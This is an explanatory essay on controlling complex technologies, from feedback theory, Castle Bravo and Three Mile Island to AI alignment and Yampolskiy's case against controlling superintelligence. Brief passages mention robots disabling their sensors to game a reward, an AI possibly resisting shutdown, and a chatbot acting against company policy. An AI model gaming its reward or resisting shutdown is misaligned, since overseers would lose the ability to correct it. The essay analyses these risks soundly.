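# Control and unintended behaviour in complex technologies, from nuclear weapons to advanced AI

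## What it means to control a technology

People control a technology to the extent that they can predict what it will do, and can correct or stop it when it does something else. This concerns engineers, accident investigators, military planners and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence (AI). *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) traces the practice back to the centrifugal governor, whose spinning balls swing outward as an engine speeds up and throttle it. Millers used the governor in the seventeenth century, and James Watt later put it on the steam engine. James Clerk Maxwell worked out the mathematics of governors in 1868. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener formalised cybernetics, the general study of feedback, in which a controller acts on the difference between a system's actual state and its intended one.

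Nuclear weapons and advanced AI have made it more important to control technology. A nuclear weapon that goes off by accident can destroy a city, and advanced AI systems sometimes do things their developers never asked for. How well anyone controls either technology depends partly on what "control" means, and a general, a factory manager and an electrical engineer all use the word differently.

### Setting goals and reaching them

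People who write about losing control of AI (roughly, no longer being able to constrain, correct or stop a system in time) seldom define control, as *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper gives the broadest recent definition, describing control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes impossible goals, such as travelling faster than light, and outcomes that would happen whatever anybody did, such as the sun rising tomorrow. It also excludes luck, so someone who wins the lottery gets what they wanted without having been in control of it.

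On this account, one of the four things a controller needs is the ability to set goals, which includes the ability to drop them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company whose trucks meet a road closed by bad weather. The company can send the parcels another way, deliver them late or cancel, if somebody has the authority to abandon the original plan. If it keeps sending trucks to the closed road, it has lost some control, even though every truck works.

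The controller also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with the setting, switches the heater on or off, and measures again. No set of instruments measures the whole environment, and what is worth measuring depends on the goal. Deciding requires some model of the immediate and later effects of each intervention. Any of these steps can fail while the rest of the loop runs normally.

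Control also requires capacity, or requisite variety, which means that the controller must have enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a powerful heater whose thermostat reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, because a heater that the installer has set never to run at full power is effectively weak for the person in the cold room.

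Finally, where parts of a system pursue their own goals, those goals must be sufficiently aligned with the system's overall goal. The company wants parcels to arrive on time and cheaply, while the driver wants to finish the route and get paid. These goals are fairly compatible, and a bonus for hitting a delivery target can align them further. The driver's goals unrelated to the job don't need to match the company's. But there is a tradeoff between alignment and variety. Drivers with wide discretion can cope with more surprises, but they also have more ways to depart from what the company wants.

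Control therefore always belongs to someone, at some level. A company does not steer its trucks, but it can control its deliveries, much as a shepherd moves a flock without directing each sheep. Some social theorists say that outsiders can never control a social system, only disturb it and see how it responds. Chin and colleagues reply that watching a system, shaping its conditions and adjusting is very close to what they mean by control. The reply is fair, but it shows the drawback of such a broad definition. They leave the meaning of "plausibly" and "reliably" to context, so two people can disagree about whether a government controls its economy and have no measurement that would settle it.

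### The engineer's test

Engineers do have such a measurement, for a narrower class of things. Liu and Barabási call a system controllable if one can drive it from any starting state to any other in finite time. For a linear system that changes in steps, the standard description is

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t).

In the linear system x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), x(t) lists the n numbers that describe the system's state at step t, and u(t) lists the inputs that the controller chooses. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes how the inputs affect it. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, ..., Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n, which means that its columns point in n independent directions. Rudolf Kalman published this condition in 1963. From a starting state of zero, the first input can push the state only along the columns of B. One step later, A has turned that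 push into one along the columns of AB, and the next input can add another push along the columns of B. No new directions appear after n steps, so if the columns do not span the whole space by then, further steps will not help.

Take two states and one input:

x₁(t+1) = ½x₁(t) + u(t)

x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t)

The input u never affects x₂. In the test, B = (1, 0) and AB = (½, 0) lie along the same line, so the rank is 1 rather than the required 2. If x₂ starts at 1, it reaches 1,024 after ten steps whatever u is, even if the controller holds x₁ exactly on target throughout.

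If the two are connected so that x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + x₁(t), AB becomes (½, 1), the rank is 2, and the system is controllable. If x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 1, an input of −4 followed by an input of 2 brings both to zero in two steps.

Observability, the counterpart of controllability, is the extent to which someone can work out a system's internal state from what they can see of it. If the gauges read y(t) = Cx(t), the system is observable when the rows of C, CA, ..., CAⁿ⁻¹ have rank n. In the connected system above, a gauge on x₁ gives no information about x₂, because x₂ does not affect x₁. The controller's input still works, but the controller cannot tell how much to apply. A gauge on x₂ is enough, however. Its first reading gives x₂, and its next reading minus twice the first gives the starting value of x₁.

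This test gives only a yes or a no, as *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) points out, and the answer can mislead. If the link from x₁ to x₂ had a strength of 0.001 instead of 1, the system would still pass, but the first input would have to be −4,000. If x₂ in the original example halved at every step instead of doubling, the system would still fail, but the unreachable state would shrink harmlessly toward zero.

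The test does not carry over directly to organisations. Liu and Barabási say that equations of this sort cannot predict anything without an accurate map of what affects what, the laws of each interaction, and the values of the parameters. Even for human cells, the available maps of protein interactions cover less than a fifth of the possible ones. Nobody has equations for how the members of an organisation, such as truck drivers, behave. Members also react to attempts to steer them, so trying to control them changes the rules that the controller was relying on.

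The developer of a neural network, the layered web of simple calculations behind modern AI, has everything on that list. The wiring, the equations and every parameter are in a file. But the properties that people want to control, such as whether an answer is honest, are not among the numbers in the file, and the equations are nonlinear. Nonlinearity alone can make the test give the wrong answer, as Liu and Barabási show with a car. A linear approximation of the car's equations of motion around a standing start fails the test, because nothing the driver does seems to affect the car's sideways position. Yet drivers get into tight parking spaces by steering, driving, steering back and reversing. The approximation leaves out the combined movement that makes this possible. No equally general test exists for nonlinear systems, and Liu and Barabási suspect that there may never be one.

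Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, got round this by sampling the model's behaviour instead of examining its internals. They asked which results a user could obtain from at least 90% of starting conversations, within a stated margin of error. In one experiment, the user requested stories at a given level of formality, on a scale from 0 to 1, and told the model after each attempt how far off it was. With only the request, none of three small language models could cover the whole scale within five turns. With five worked examples in the prompt, two of them could. Larger models did better on a related test, so these results may not hold for the most capable systems. The guarantees apply only to the prompts, starting conversations and scoring tool that the experimenters chose. *When control meets large language models*, a survey by Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues (2026),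 reports that most of the methods people actually use to steer generated text have no guarantees at all.

### Twelve disturbances and three responses

Requisite variety can also be stated exactly, without equations of motion. Its originator, the British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, set it out as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance determines the row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column gets a different outcome for every disturbance.

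Suppose there are 12 disturbances and 3 responses, with a table row for each disturbance and a column for each response. Any given outcome appears at most once in each column, so it can occur in at most 3 of the 12 rows. The regulator therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 12/3 = 4, whichever responses it chooses. If variety is measured in base-2 logarithms, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. Here that is 3.58 − 1.58 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

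Four is the minimum, and a badly arranged table leaves more outcomes. Having many responses also does not guarantee the outcome one wants. Ashby gives another table, with five disturbances and four responses, in which the regulator can always secure outcome a, can secure b against all but one disturbance, and cannot secure c.

A controller does not always need at least as many responses as there are disturbances, although people often quote the law in that stronger form. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* explains that some systems absorb disturbances without any response. A bacterium has about two actions, moving around more or moving around less, yet it copes with a complicated environment of foods and poisons. Ashby allowed for this. If each outcome may appear twice in a column, the floor in the example drops from 4 to 2. So a designer who cannot give the controller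 more responses can instead make many different disturbances end in the same harmless result, as thick walls do for a heated room.

Ashby wrote that, under the law of requisite variety, Hitler's power to regulate Germany was "just 1 man-power", although people said his control was total. That is true of one man acting alone, but a dictator gets more variety by delegating to people who respond on his behalf. He then depends on their goals matching his, which is the alignment requirement again.

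### Designers, operators and society

Ashby also separated the regulator, which holds an outcome steady, from the controller, who chooses that outcome. The better the regulator, the more complete the controller's power over the result. With a real technology, at least three parties could set the target, and *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* shows how different the control problem looks to each.

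Wiener saw control as the designer's problem. He compared it to Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to do his chores and then cannot make it stop. The broom does what he told it, but the apprentice had no exact account of what he wanted and no command for ending the work. Wiener added that a machine can outplay its designer as long as the legal moves are knowable, a clear score ranks them, and the machine can adjust its moves to raise the score.

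An operator or user is in a different position. The essay retells a security writer's story about Jessica, a teenager with an old hand-me-down laptop that she barely understands. She has no money for protective software and no time to learn the free alternatives, and intruders record her through her camera and microphone. Computer security developed around military and corporate organisations with staff to run it, and its products suit those customers. A designer could find such a product working as intended even though Jessica controls nothing. Professional operators face a milder version of this problem. A truck driver can check the brakes, use them and report a fault, but did not design them and cannot redesign them on the road.

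Society at large lives with the effects of every technology but neither designs nor operates most of them. Its difficulty starts with setting goals. In 1973 the planning theorists Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued that a plural society has no undisputed public good for policy to aim at. If so, society can fall short of control before it tries to monitor a technology or intervene. Knowing what a designer intended does not remove the need to find out what the technology does. The essay warns against relying on designers' motives with the story of Robert Moses, the New York official who supposedly had bridges built low to keep buses, and so poor people, away from the beaches. Later work discredited the story.

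A technology can be under any of the three kinds of control without being under the others. An operator may have perfect command of a system whose targets the public would never have chosen, or a government may forbid a use that no designer knows how to prevent. A company's announcement that its technology is under control is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose control it means.

### Behaviour that nobody wanted

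Unintended behaviour is behaviour the designer did not want, whether or not any part has broken. It has four main sources, and the thermostat can illustrate most of them.

A part can break. The temperature sensor sticks at 15°C, and the heater runs all night in a room that is already hot.

A technology's specification can be wrong even when every part works. The essay on the control problem mentions robots whose designers wanted them to finish a job but rewarded them when their sensors detected no work left to do. The robots learned to collect the reward by disabling their sensors.

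Parts that each work correctly can interact in ways nobody expected. If one person sets a heater to keep a room above 22°C and another sets an air conditioner to keep it below 20°C, both machines work as specified but run at full power against each other. In a house this wastes electricity. Such interactions are far more dangerous when events follow one another too fast for anyone to step in, a condition the sociologist Charles Perrow called tight coupling.

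A technology can face conditions its designer did not foresee, as when a heater has to work in a blizzard colder than any it was built for.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A spare sensor protects against a broken sensor but not against a badly chosen reward. Real cases do not always fit a single category. Chin and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that offered customers discounts against company policy, and they class it as a failure of alignment. Such a case can occur without anything breaking. The cause could be a wrong specification or a customer's question that nobody had anticipated, and deciding between the two would require a complete written statement of how the chatbot was supposed to behave. No such statement exists for a system that learned its behaviour from examples.

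### A weapon and a general tool

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses or, in a wider sense, both beneficial and harmful ones. Nuclear fission heats the water in power stations and drives the explosion in a bomb. The material and knowledge used to make the bomb are dual-use, although the bomb itself has only one use.

With AI, the finished product is also dual-use. Nosrati and colleagues describe language models that help regulate the voltage on an electricity grid. They also describe AttackLLM, a system of language models that studied the data and design documents of a water-treatment testbed and produced 159 ways of attacking it, compared with 36 from human experts. The system was meant to find weaknesses so that defenders could fix them, but the same list would be useful to an attacker. This is much of the reason the spread of such tools is hard to govern.

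Nuclear weapons and advanced AI are useful to compare because they differ in almost everything that affects control. A nuclear weapon has a narrow purpose, and its designers can say in one sentence what they want from it: it should explode when the proper authority orders it and at no other time. They build it from parts they have specified, using physics that scientists have studied since the 1930s. Many of the surprises come from outside the weapon, from fires, crashes and human error.

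The developers of a large language model choose the training data, an objective and a procedure, and the procedure sets the model's parameters, which number in the hundreds of billions or more in the largest models. Training usually has a later stage in which people compare the model's answers and a second model learns to predict their preferences. The developers then adjust the first model to score well on those predictions. Nosrati and colleagues describe this stage as a control loop, with human feedback as the signal. That description is correct, but the loop acts on a sample of behaviour during training, and users will later make requests that the sample did not include. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, cannot write down everything a model should do, because it is meant to be used for things they have not thought of.

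The contrast between nuclear weapons and AI models is one of degree. Nuclear weapons belong to military organisations full of people, radars and computers, whose behaviour physics does little to explain, and AI models run on ordinary hardware with a power supply that somebody can cut.

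## Why designers cannot always predict what they build

Even designers who choose every part of a device can be wrong about what it will do. Their science may be incomplete, or small errors in their measurements may grow until a forecast is useless. Some systems have to be run before anyone can know what they will do, and no general method can answer certain questions about computer programs. People often confuse these limits, but each rules out something different and allows different workarounds.

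### The Castle Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. The designers expected about 6 megatons, the force of 6 million tons of TNT. The bomb produced 15 megatons, which is still the largest yield of any American nuclear test.

Bravo was the first American test of a solid fusion fuel, lithium deuteride. The designers were relying on lithium-6, which made up about 40% of the lithium. In the usual account, they wrongly assumed that the rest, lithium-7, was inert, and it supplied much of the unexpected energy. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* (2014) also attributes the surprise to a misjudgement of the fuel. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *Castle Bravo revisited*, doubts that anybody simply ignored lithium-7. As he understands it, the designers were unsure how well it would burn and had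 already planned a separate test of it.

Castle Bravo's designers had estimated how wrong their prediction might be. *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a government history, cites a telegram of 18 February 1954 that gave 15 megatons as an upper limit, unlikely but worth allowing for in safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already insisted on keeping aircraft far enough away to be safe from an even larger explosion, which may have saved their crews.

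The fallout was a much bigger surprise. Within five hours, potentially lethal amounts were reaching the uninhabited northern islands of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away. People lived further south in the atoll, and according to Brookings many of them mistook the powdery fallout for snow and played in it. About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. So did the 23 crew members of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, one of whom died. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the bomb, says the fallout covered 7,000 square miles and the public outcry helped bring about the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

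Kunkle and Ristvet blame the harm from Bravo's fallout on a mistaken theory about the cloud. After a 10.4-megaton test called Mike in 1952, scientists could account for only about 5% of the debris, and many concluded that the rest had stayed in the stratosphere. Bravo's planners therefore assumed that the dangerous fallout would come from a column 15 miles wide. It actually came from a cloud about 100 miles wide, which dropped coarse grains of coral within hours. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told the press that the wind had shifted. Kunkle and Ristvet reject this because the winds that mattered were only about 10 degrees off the forecast, which was within the normal error.

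They say the high yield "only exacerbated the situation" and that Bravo would have contaminated the islands at its design yield too. Their evidence is Castle Union, a 6.9-megaton test eight weeks later, whose cloud was 45 miles across after ten minutes. They consider that close enough to Bravo's to support their claim, but Bravo's cloud was 75 miles across at the same age, so it covered nearly three times the area. Their table of radiation doses is better evidence. Castle Yankee, at 13.5 megatons, gave Rongelap about 1% of the dose that Bravo did. Yankee exploded on a barge in the lagoon, where it threw up less coral, and the winds were different, so yield alone clearly does not determine fallout. But nobody exploded 6 megatons on Bravo's reef in the same wind, so the size of the doses from such an explosion is a guess.

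The planners had added safety margins. They counted fallout for 12 hours instead of 6, included smaller particles than before and widened the danger zone. These margins allowed for wrong numbers in the model, but the model itself was wrong. Wellerstein thinks the disaster was "utterly avoidable". He says Mike had produced similar contamination, but it blew over open sea, and the monitoring seems to have covered only the islands. Kunkle and Ristvet, who worked for Los Alamos and the Defense Department, judge the planners less harshly, but they report that the scientist who directed the sampling flights at Mike had warned in July 1953 of possible fallout from the top of Mike's cloud.

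When the science is incomplete, designers cannot trust a calculation far outside the conditions in which the theory has been tested. They can still work out an upper limit, as the bomb's designers did, and take precautions that do not depend on the best estimate. Before the Mike test, the task force moved the people of the nearest inhabited atoll onto a ship. If it had done the same for Rongelap, the islanders would have been safe from the fallout whichever theory was right.

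### How small errors grow

More research can fill a gap in the science, but it helps much less where small errors grow quickly, because then even the right equations give good forecasts only for a limited time. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using numbers from a printout, which gave three decimal places where the machine had stored six. The rounding errors grew until the new run looked nothing like the old one.

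In a chaotic system like this, an initial error δ₀ grows on average as

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt),

where λ measures how fast two nearly identical starting states move apart. If a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the measurement's precision. Suppose errors double every day, so that λ = ln 2 per day. Measuring a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by ln 1000/ln 2, or about ten days, and another thousandfold improvement adds another ten. If errors grew linearly instead, a thousandfold improvement would make the forecast last a thousand times as long.

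The planners of the Castle tests argued about whether a hydrogen bomb might set off a typhoon, as Commander Elbert Pate, a weather officer, had suggested. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, photographs of the earlier tests showed no such effect, and in 1955 the meteorologist B. J. Mason called it a misconception that a slight disturbance almost anywhere in the atmosphere would grow rapidly. Later work on chaos contradicted Mason's general claim, but it did not show that Pate was right. A bomb changes next month's weather in the same sense that a ship's wake does, and nobody could aim the change or trace a particular storm back to it.

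Chaos rules out detailed forecasts beyond a certain point in time, but averages often remain predictable because the error cannot grow larger than the range within which the system varies. Nobody can predict whether it will rain on Rongelap on a given afternoon next year, but the monthly mean temperature in the Marshall Islands stays close to 80°F all year.

A chaotic system can still be controlled, as long as the controller can keep measuring and correcting it. If errors double daily, someone who brings the system back to within one unit of its target every morning will find it no more than about two units off the next day. The sensitivity can even help, since a small push now has a large effect later. But nobody can make such corrections once a bomb has gone off.

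### Behaviour that someone has to simulate

Even with perfect equations and measurements, designers may have to simulate a system one step at a time to find out what it will do. In 1997 the philosopher Mark Bedau defined a system's behaviour as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts, their rules and the outside conditions, but only by such simulation.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, shows how a designer can know all of a system's rules and still be unable to predict what it will do without running it. It is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow the same rule at each step. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live cells, the glider, reappears every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Anyone who has noticed this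 can predict, without simulating the steps, that a glider on an otherwise empty grid will be a million squares further along the diagonal after 4 million steps. Another pattern of five live cells, the R-pentomino, spreads irregularly and does not settle down until step 1,103. Nobody knows how to work out that number from the rules without running them.

Nothing about the R-pentomino is mysterious, because every step follows from the rule. Strong emergence would be different. A strongly emergent property would belong to the whole and have effects of its own that no amount of information about the parts would allow anyone to derive, even by perfect simulation. Some philosophers think consciousness may be like this. Bedau found the idea uncomfortably close to magic, and engineers have not needed it to explain any machine. (People also use "emergent" more loosely, for abilities that appear abruptly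 as AI models get larger.)

Designers have no shortcut for predicting the behaviour of a weakly emergent system, but they can still simulate it, as engineers do with many systems they cannot solve on paper. They may also be able to make rougher predictions. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata whose details nobody can predict without running them. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks and found that simpler rules could reproduce the large-scale behaviour. A designer who cares only about large-scale behaviour may therefore not need to predict the details.

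The designer has to supply a simulation's starting state and all its outside inputs, but can supply only what they think of, which is one reason testing has limits.

### What no program can check

No software can inspect every program and correctly report whether it would ever do something forbidden. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

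The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program would ever send a forbidden command. For any program P and any input, we could write a new program that first runs P on that input, with P blocked from sending anything, and then sends the forbidden command. The new program would send the command if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore determine whether any program finishes on any input, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do that.

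*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and shows that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI always gives acceptable outputs, even with a precise definition of "acceptable". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches the same conclusion but notes that the theorem does not cover facts about a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states. Safety is not such a fact, because it depends on the program's behaviour.

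The theorem rules out only a checker that gives the right answer for every arbitrary program. A checker can still be right about many programs if it may answer "don't know" about the others, which a cautious engineer can then reject. The theorem also does not apply to some kinds of program. Melo and colleagues point out that a neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes. If its input has L bits, one could in principle check all 2^L inputs. This makes the problem decidable, but the check is impractical because 100 bits already allow about 10³⁰ inputs. Cleverer methods avoid trying every input, but Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reports that checking even simple properties of a common type of network is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. These are worst-case results, as he notes, and a restricted system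 may be much easier to check.

Engineers can also design a system to guarantee acceptable outputs. Melo and colleagues suggest a filter that tests each output and replaces an unacceptable one with a harmless default. Every output is then acceptable, provided that the model always finishes and that somebody can write the test. The guarantee fails if the model runs in a loop, where it acts, looks at the result and acts again, because the loop may never end and a test of single outputs does not cover their combined effect. To prevent an endless loop, Melo and colleagues propose forcing the system to stop after a set number of steps.

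The best-known example of verification at scale is seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that its code always follows its specification, and a computer checked every step of the proof. Their *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* explains that they had designed the kernel to keep the proof manageable. Rice's theorem did not rule out the proof, because they needed to verify only one program and did not need a method for all programs.

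The 2009 version of the proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, worked correctly. The kernel is also small. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) gives its size as about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code, with complicated jobs such as memory management left outside, and reports that writing such proofs by hand is very expensive. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) describes a system that may lower that cost by having a language model propose the steps of a proof and fixed rules repair them. Cheaper proofs would still depend on people supplying a specification, and the seL4 project warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Nobody has a complete specification for a general-purpose AI model.

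### Yampolskiy's case against control

Yampolskiy believes that results like Rice's add up to something much stronger. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concludes that nobody can build a superintelligence, a system smarter than any person, that is both safe and under human control. Together with his earlier paper on unpredictability, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Control has to work in the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because people will eventually have to face one.
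2. Nobody can predict all the decisions of a system smarter than they are.
3. Nobody can verify that such a system is safe, because no general test for safety exists.
4. A regulator needs a model of what it regulates, and people cannot model a superintelligence.
5. Every way of directing such a system gives up either safety or control.
6. When a mistake could end humanity, partial safety is not enough.

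Yampolskiy's proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable starts by supposing that a person could accurately predict its decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and so would be just as smart, but a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. The proof rules out an unaided person predicting every decision, but it does not show that any particular decision is unpredictable. For example, even a brilliant chess program is predictable when it has only one legal move. Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes and statistics can remain predictable. He says the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know its next move but could predict that it would try to win.

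The argument about verification has the same gap. No test works for every possible AI, but someone might still be able to verify the one a company is about to build. Yampolskiy grants that this objection is correct in theory, but replies that in practice the first general AI will not come from people who design for safety. He says a large AI conference drew about 10,000 people and its safety workshop perhaps 100. Even if that 1% were ten times as productive as everyone else, they would have only about a 9% chance of building general AI first.

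This reply relies on a guess about who will win a race, not on a theorem. Attendance at a workshop is a poor measure of how a company will build its systems, and a system can be safe even if nobody designed it for verification. A better version of the reply is that developers train today's leading models instead of assembling them from proven parts, so even a developer who cares deeply about safety ends up with something close to an arbitrary program.

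Yampolskiy's case that people must choose between safety and control starts with a paradox. An AI ordered to "Disobey!" disobeys whether or not it follows the order, so no AI can obey every order. But control, as defined at the outset, covers only attainable goals, and a machine that cannot carry out a contradictory order may still stop whenever someone tells it to. Yampolskiy then imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. The car might stop dead on the motorway, pull onto the shoulder, or find a rest stop because it guesses why the passenger asked. At the far end of the scale, it drives to the gym without any order because it judges that the passenger needs exercise. Yampolskiy sees control decreasing along this scale. Yet a passenger who wants to stop safely has more control over a car that uses the shoulder than over one that stops in traffic. The passenger does lose control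 when the car drives to the gym, because the car has chosen the goal.

The claim about models is based on a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, who showed that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. A regulator can be adequate without being such a model. A thermostat, for example, keeps most rooms comfortable although it contains no model of draughts, sunshine or people leaving doors open.

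Yampolskiy quotes Ashby's argument that control by correcting errors can never be perfect. A thermostat detects a disturbance only through the error that the disturbance causes, so if it kept the error at exactly zero, it would receive no information and could not regulate the temperature. That is true, and small errors in room temperature are harmless, but Yampolskiy's point is that some errors are not. In an interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises, he compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He says it would take the most complex software ever written, running without bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance if one appeared. The comparison goes too far, because physics forbids perpetual motion but no known law forbids good enough software. A bug also would not necessarily cause a loss of control.

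Still, the point about second chances is the strongest part of Yampolskiy's case. Correction works when people notice an error, can act faster than it grows, and survive the first one. The system must also be unable to disable its controller, just as a heater cannot unplug its thermostat. Yampolskiy cites research suggesting that an advanced AI might try to stop people from switching it off, since it could not reach its goals once it was off. If it succeeded, they would lose the means of correction just when they needed it. Whether this will happen depends on how particular systems behave and what they have the power to do, and no impossibility theorem settles it.

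He also says that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims that the control problem is solvable. *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, his publisher's announcement of a later book, goes further and says that nobody should develop AI without such proof. It is reasonable to require proof from people before they take a grave risk. But the lack of proof that AI can be controlled does not establish the 2020 paper's claim that no safe design exists.

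Elsewhere in the same paper, Yampolskiy is more moderate. He agrees that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and that narrow systems in general can be made safe. He suggests combining many narrow systems in place of one general one, giving up some ability for more control. He also thinks people can make AI safer in proportion to the effort they put in, even if it never becomes completely safe.

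## Accidents caused by interacting parts

Replacing one general AI with many narrow ones, as Yampolskiy suggests, would make each part easier to check. But parts that are each safe can still be dangerous when they interact. Charles Perrow made this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979. He thought some technologies will have serious accidents however well people build and run them. By "normal" he meant that these accidents follow from the structure of the system, not that they are common.

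### Perrow's grid

In most accidents, a part fails and the damage spreads in a way the designers had foreseen. Perrow used the term "system accident" for cases where several failures, each perhaps trivial, combine in a way that nobody expected and that the operators cannot understand at the time.

Two conditions make system accidents likely. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect one another in unexpected ways. It tends to be high when parts share a power supply or do several jobs at once, and when operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. The other is tight coupling, the lack of time or slack to intervene. An assembly line has neither property, because anyone can see which station has stopped, and the line can stand idle during the repair. An overheating chemical reactor may have both. Perrow sorted technologies by the two conditions, relying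 on his own judgement because he had no way to measure either:

| | Simple, visible interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, railways | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, post offices | Universities, mines, research firms |

Perrow argued that no organisation could properly manage the technologies in the top right of the grid, which are both complex and tightly coupled. Tight coupling calls for central authority and drilled responses, because small mishaps grow quickly, but complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. He thought an organisation could not combine the two. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought society could tolerate aircraft and chemical plants and make them safer.

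Adding safety devices does not necessarily prevent accidents, because each device is another part that can fail. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that the designers had added late as a safety measure came loose inside the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit. It blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Backups can also protect less than a simple calculation implies. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of what past disasters imply for AI, note that organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of individual components and then ignore the tiny result. Suppose each of two backup pumps fails once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail once in a million attempts. But if a maintenance crew leaves both pumps' valves shut once in 10,000 times, the chance of losing both is about a hundred times the calculated figure. A third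 pump maintained by the same crew would hardly help, because they would probably leave its valve shut too.

### Three Mile Island

The Three Mile Island reactor, in Pennsylvania, used two loops of water. Water in the primary loop carried heat from the core to the steam generators, where water in the secondary loop boiled into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressuriser, partly full of steam, kept the pressure in the primary loop high enough to stop the water there from boiling.

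At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary loop stopped. Workers had been clearing a blocked filter, and water had probably leaked into the air line that controlled the filter's valves. Backup pumps started, but no water reached the steam generators because someone had left two valves shut after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the lights showing that they were shut, and the operators took eight minutes to find the problem.

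Meanwhile the primary loop had heated up. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction. The fuel still gave off heat, as it does for days after a shutdown. The relief valve should have closed about ten seconds later, but it stuck open, and cooling water began to escape through it. A light on the control panel showed only whether the valve was receiving the electric current that opened it. When the light went out, the operators concluded that the valve had closed.

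After two minutes the falling pressure set off emergency pumps, which forced water into the primary loop. The operators saw the water level in the pressuriser rising. They had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill, because without its cushion of steam a surge in pressure could burst the pipes. So they shut off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other. They had no gauge for the water level in the core, and took a high level in the pressuriser to mean the whole loop was full. But water in the loop was boiling, and the steam was pushing water up into the pressuriser while the loop as a whole ran low.

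There were clues that the relief valve was open. The pipe leading from it was hot, but the valve had leaked for weeks, so the operators were used to a hot pipe. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were behind the main panel. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the printer that logged them fell far behind.

After more than an hour, the main circulating pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam mixed with water. The operators shut the pumps down to avoid wrecking them, and the core lost most of its remaining cooling. At 6:22 a.m., on the suggestion of a supervisor who had just arrived, they stopped the leak by closing another valve behind the relief valve. By then more than a third of the cooling water had escaped. About half the core melted, but very little radiation reached the public.

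The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, blamed "people-related problems and not equipment problems", as Physics Today's *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident* reported. But the commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* also found that equipment failures had helped to hide the plant's condition from the operators, and that their training had left them unprepared. Perrow thought the operators' actions could be called "operator error" only in hindsight, since each action fitted the readings and their training.

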